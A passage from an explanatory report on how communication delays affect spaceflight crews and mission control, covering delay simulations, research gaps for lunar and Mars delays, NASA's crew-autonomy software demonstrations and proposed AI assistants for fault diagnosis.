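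This might suggest that delay does little harm, or that independence helps enough to outweigh the harm. The study cannot separate the effects of delay and independence because, as Karasinski and colleagues point out, the two changed together. A later test could separate them by comparing crews that differ in only one of the two.

The programme's longest simulation lasted 520 days, with a crew of six and a one-way delay that varied between 8 and 736 seconds. Personal messages were important for coping with isolation, but Rader and colleagues report that the European crew members had six to eight times as much personal communication as the Russians. Such differences make it hard to attribute a crew's mood to delay alone, as does the passage of time. In another simulation at the same facility, Fischer and Mosier found that crew members' sense of unity with the ground seemed to decline more with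 the length of the mission than with delay.

Independence also shifts authority from mission control to the crew. People who had lived in a NASA ground habitat told interviewers that they relied more on one another under delay and welcomed less micromanagement. They also ignored messages from mission control that were outdated or irrelevant to the current task. Ignoring a message is reasonable when the situation it describes no longer exists, as with the advice against pump B, but a crew can also wrongly dismiss a warning as outdated. Mission control staff in the tests of message rules said that delay made it harder to assert themselves with the crew.

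### Delays that hardly anyone has tested

NASA's two reviews of this research found large gaps at both ends of the range of delays. In 2024 Parisi and colleagues classified 32 results from 22 papers. Of these, 28 concerned delays between 30 seconds and 22 minutes each way, and only one a delay like those expected on the Moon. That result came from a test of air traffic controllers talking to pilots of uncrewed aircraft, in which a five-second delay was less acceptable than a one-second delay. The 2025 review used a different selection of studies. Of the 15 that were relevant to spaceflight and focused on delay, two involved lunar delays.

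The size of the lunar delay is uncertain. Karasinski and colleagues give a range of 4 to 12 seconds each way, while Braided Communications cites estimates of up to 20. NASA's flight operations staff consider the lunar delay a lower priority, but the Apollo 16 example suggests it could prevent them from correcting small mistakes in time.

A newer experiment in remote medicine adds a little evidence. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned beginners to learn stitching from a remote instructor either almost in real time or with a four-second delay. The delayed group took longer to complete five stitches, although the difference had shrunk by the fifth, and their instructors reported a higher mental workload. Stitch quality did not differ between the groups. The participants were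 practising a simple, planned task, so the result is weak evidence about emergencies in which several people talk at once.

The 2024 review found no study of problem-solving at the longest Mars delay, 22 minutes each way. The four papers on problem-solving under a Mars-like delay all used five minutes each way, which lets a crew ask about a fault and receive an answer within 15 minutes. At the longest delay, the crew would wait at least 44 minutes for an answer, longer than the half hour the Station's controllers needed to discover that their restart had not fixed the cooling loop. The crew would therefore have to lead the investigation, which is a different task from following delayed advice.

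To fill the gap in research on lunar communication delays, Parisi and colleagues planned laboratory studies with delays from 0 to 10 seconds, and NASA planned to include lunar delays in later simulations in its ground habitat.

### Software in place of a ground team

Most of these experiments tested conversations between people. NASA has also tested software that does some of the controllers' work, so that fewer conversations are needed. In a demonstration on the Station, astronauts managed the Total Organic Carbon Analyzer, a water-quality instrument that specialists on the ground normally manage. Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the software, which monitored 22 readings, could detect 70 faults and planned up to six activities at a time, two to three weeks ahead. It also gave astronauts diagrams and data that crews do not usually see.

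During the seven-month demonstration, astronauts used the software 22 times to manage the analyser and a set of laptops. Together, the astronauts and software had an 88% success rate with the analyser. This is good evidence that a crew can take over some specialist work on a real spacecraft. But Frank gives no success rate for the usual ground team and does not separate the software's mistakes from the astronauts'. Astronauts also have time to think when managing the analyser, which they would not have if a cooling pump failed.

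Another demonstration automated the start-up of a rack of experiments. An astronaut began the procedure with a single action. The software then issued 59 commands, monitored 236 readings and handled faults, work that normally involves three flight controllers. With that one action, the astronaut approved the whole procedure in advance, much as Perseverance's operators approve a plan file. Flight controllers still decided when the astronaut should start.

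Software will have even more to do when nobody is aboard. NASA designed Gateway, a planned station near the Moon, to have a crew for only a few months a year and, when empty, to run for up to 21 days without help from Earth. To show how a habitat might do this, engineers built a vehicle system manager that combines a planner, an executive and diagnosis software, as Remote Agent did on Deep Space 1.

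The planner schedules when each piece of equipment may draw power, within limits such as the total power available or the longest time a device can stay off. It calculates a new schedule every five minutes, or sooner if something fails. In the main demonstration, the manager ran a partly simulated habitat through a 55-minute eclipse, when the solar panels produced no power. It controlled 13 pieces of real and simulated equipment, monitored 208 readings and could respond to 159 faults. Engineers tried eight scenarios, some with failures, and later expanded the system to 24 pieces of equipment.

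Frank's 2019 account describes the manager only in ground demonstrations. The 21 days required of Gateway are about 550 times as long as the eclipse, so the tests show that the parts work together but give little evidence of how they would handle slow wear or several faults over weeks. Engineers had also adapted the diagnosis software for Orion, NASA's capsule for lunar crews, using a model of about 5,000 faults. They tested an earlier version on the ground with data from Orion's first test flight, and flight controllers judged that it would help them understand failures faster.

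### Proposed AI assistants

Diagnosis software of this kind can identify only the faults that engineers included in its model. If the readings fit several of these faults, it lists them all as possible causes. In the 2013 cooling failure, people had to work out a cause that no single procedure covered, and an isolated crew would need help with that kind of problem.

Mavrakis and colleagues propose using AI models that interpret both images and text to help a crew diagnose faults and change its plans. Astronauts could try a repair on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the spacecraft, before touching the real equipment. The crew would still make the final decision. Their position paper reports no experiment with these assistants.

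A useful test would give crews an unfamiliar fault and an assistant that is sometimes wrong, with a delay long enough to rule out timely help from Earth. Researchers could measure the assistant's accuracy and count how often astronauts accepted bad advice or rejected good advice, to see whether their trust in the assistant matched its reliability. They could then compare the results with those of crews using only manuals and conventional diagnosis software.

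The same paper suggests using deepfakes, artificial video or audio of real people, to let astronauts hold casual conversations with an imitation of a relative. Karasinski and colleagues report that crew members in delay simulations missed hearing their families' voices and treasured the recordings they received. But those recordings came from the families themselves, and nobody has shown that an imitation would give the same comfort.
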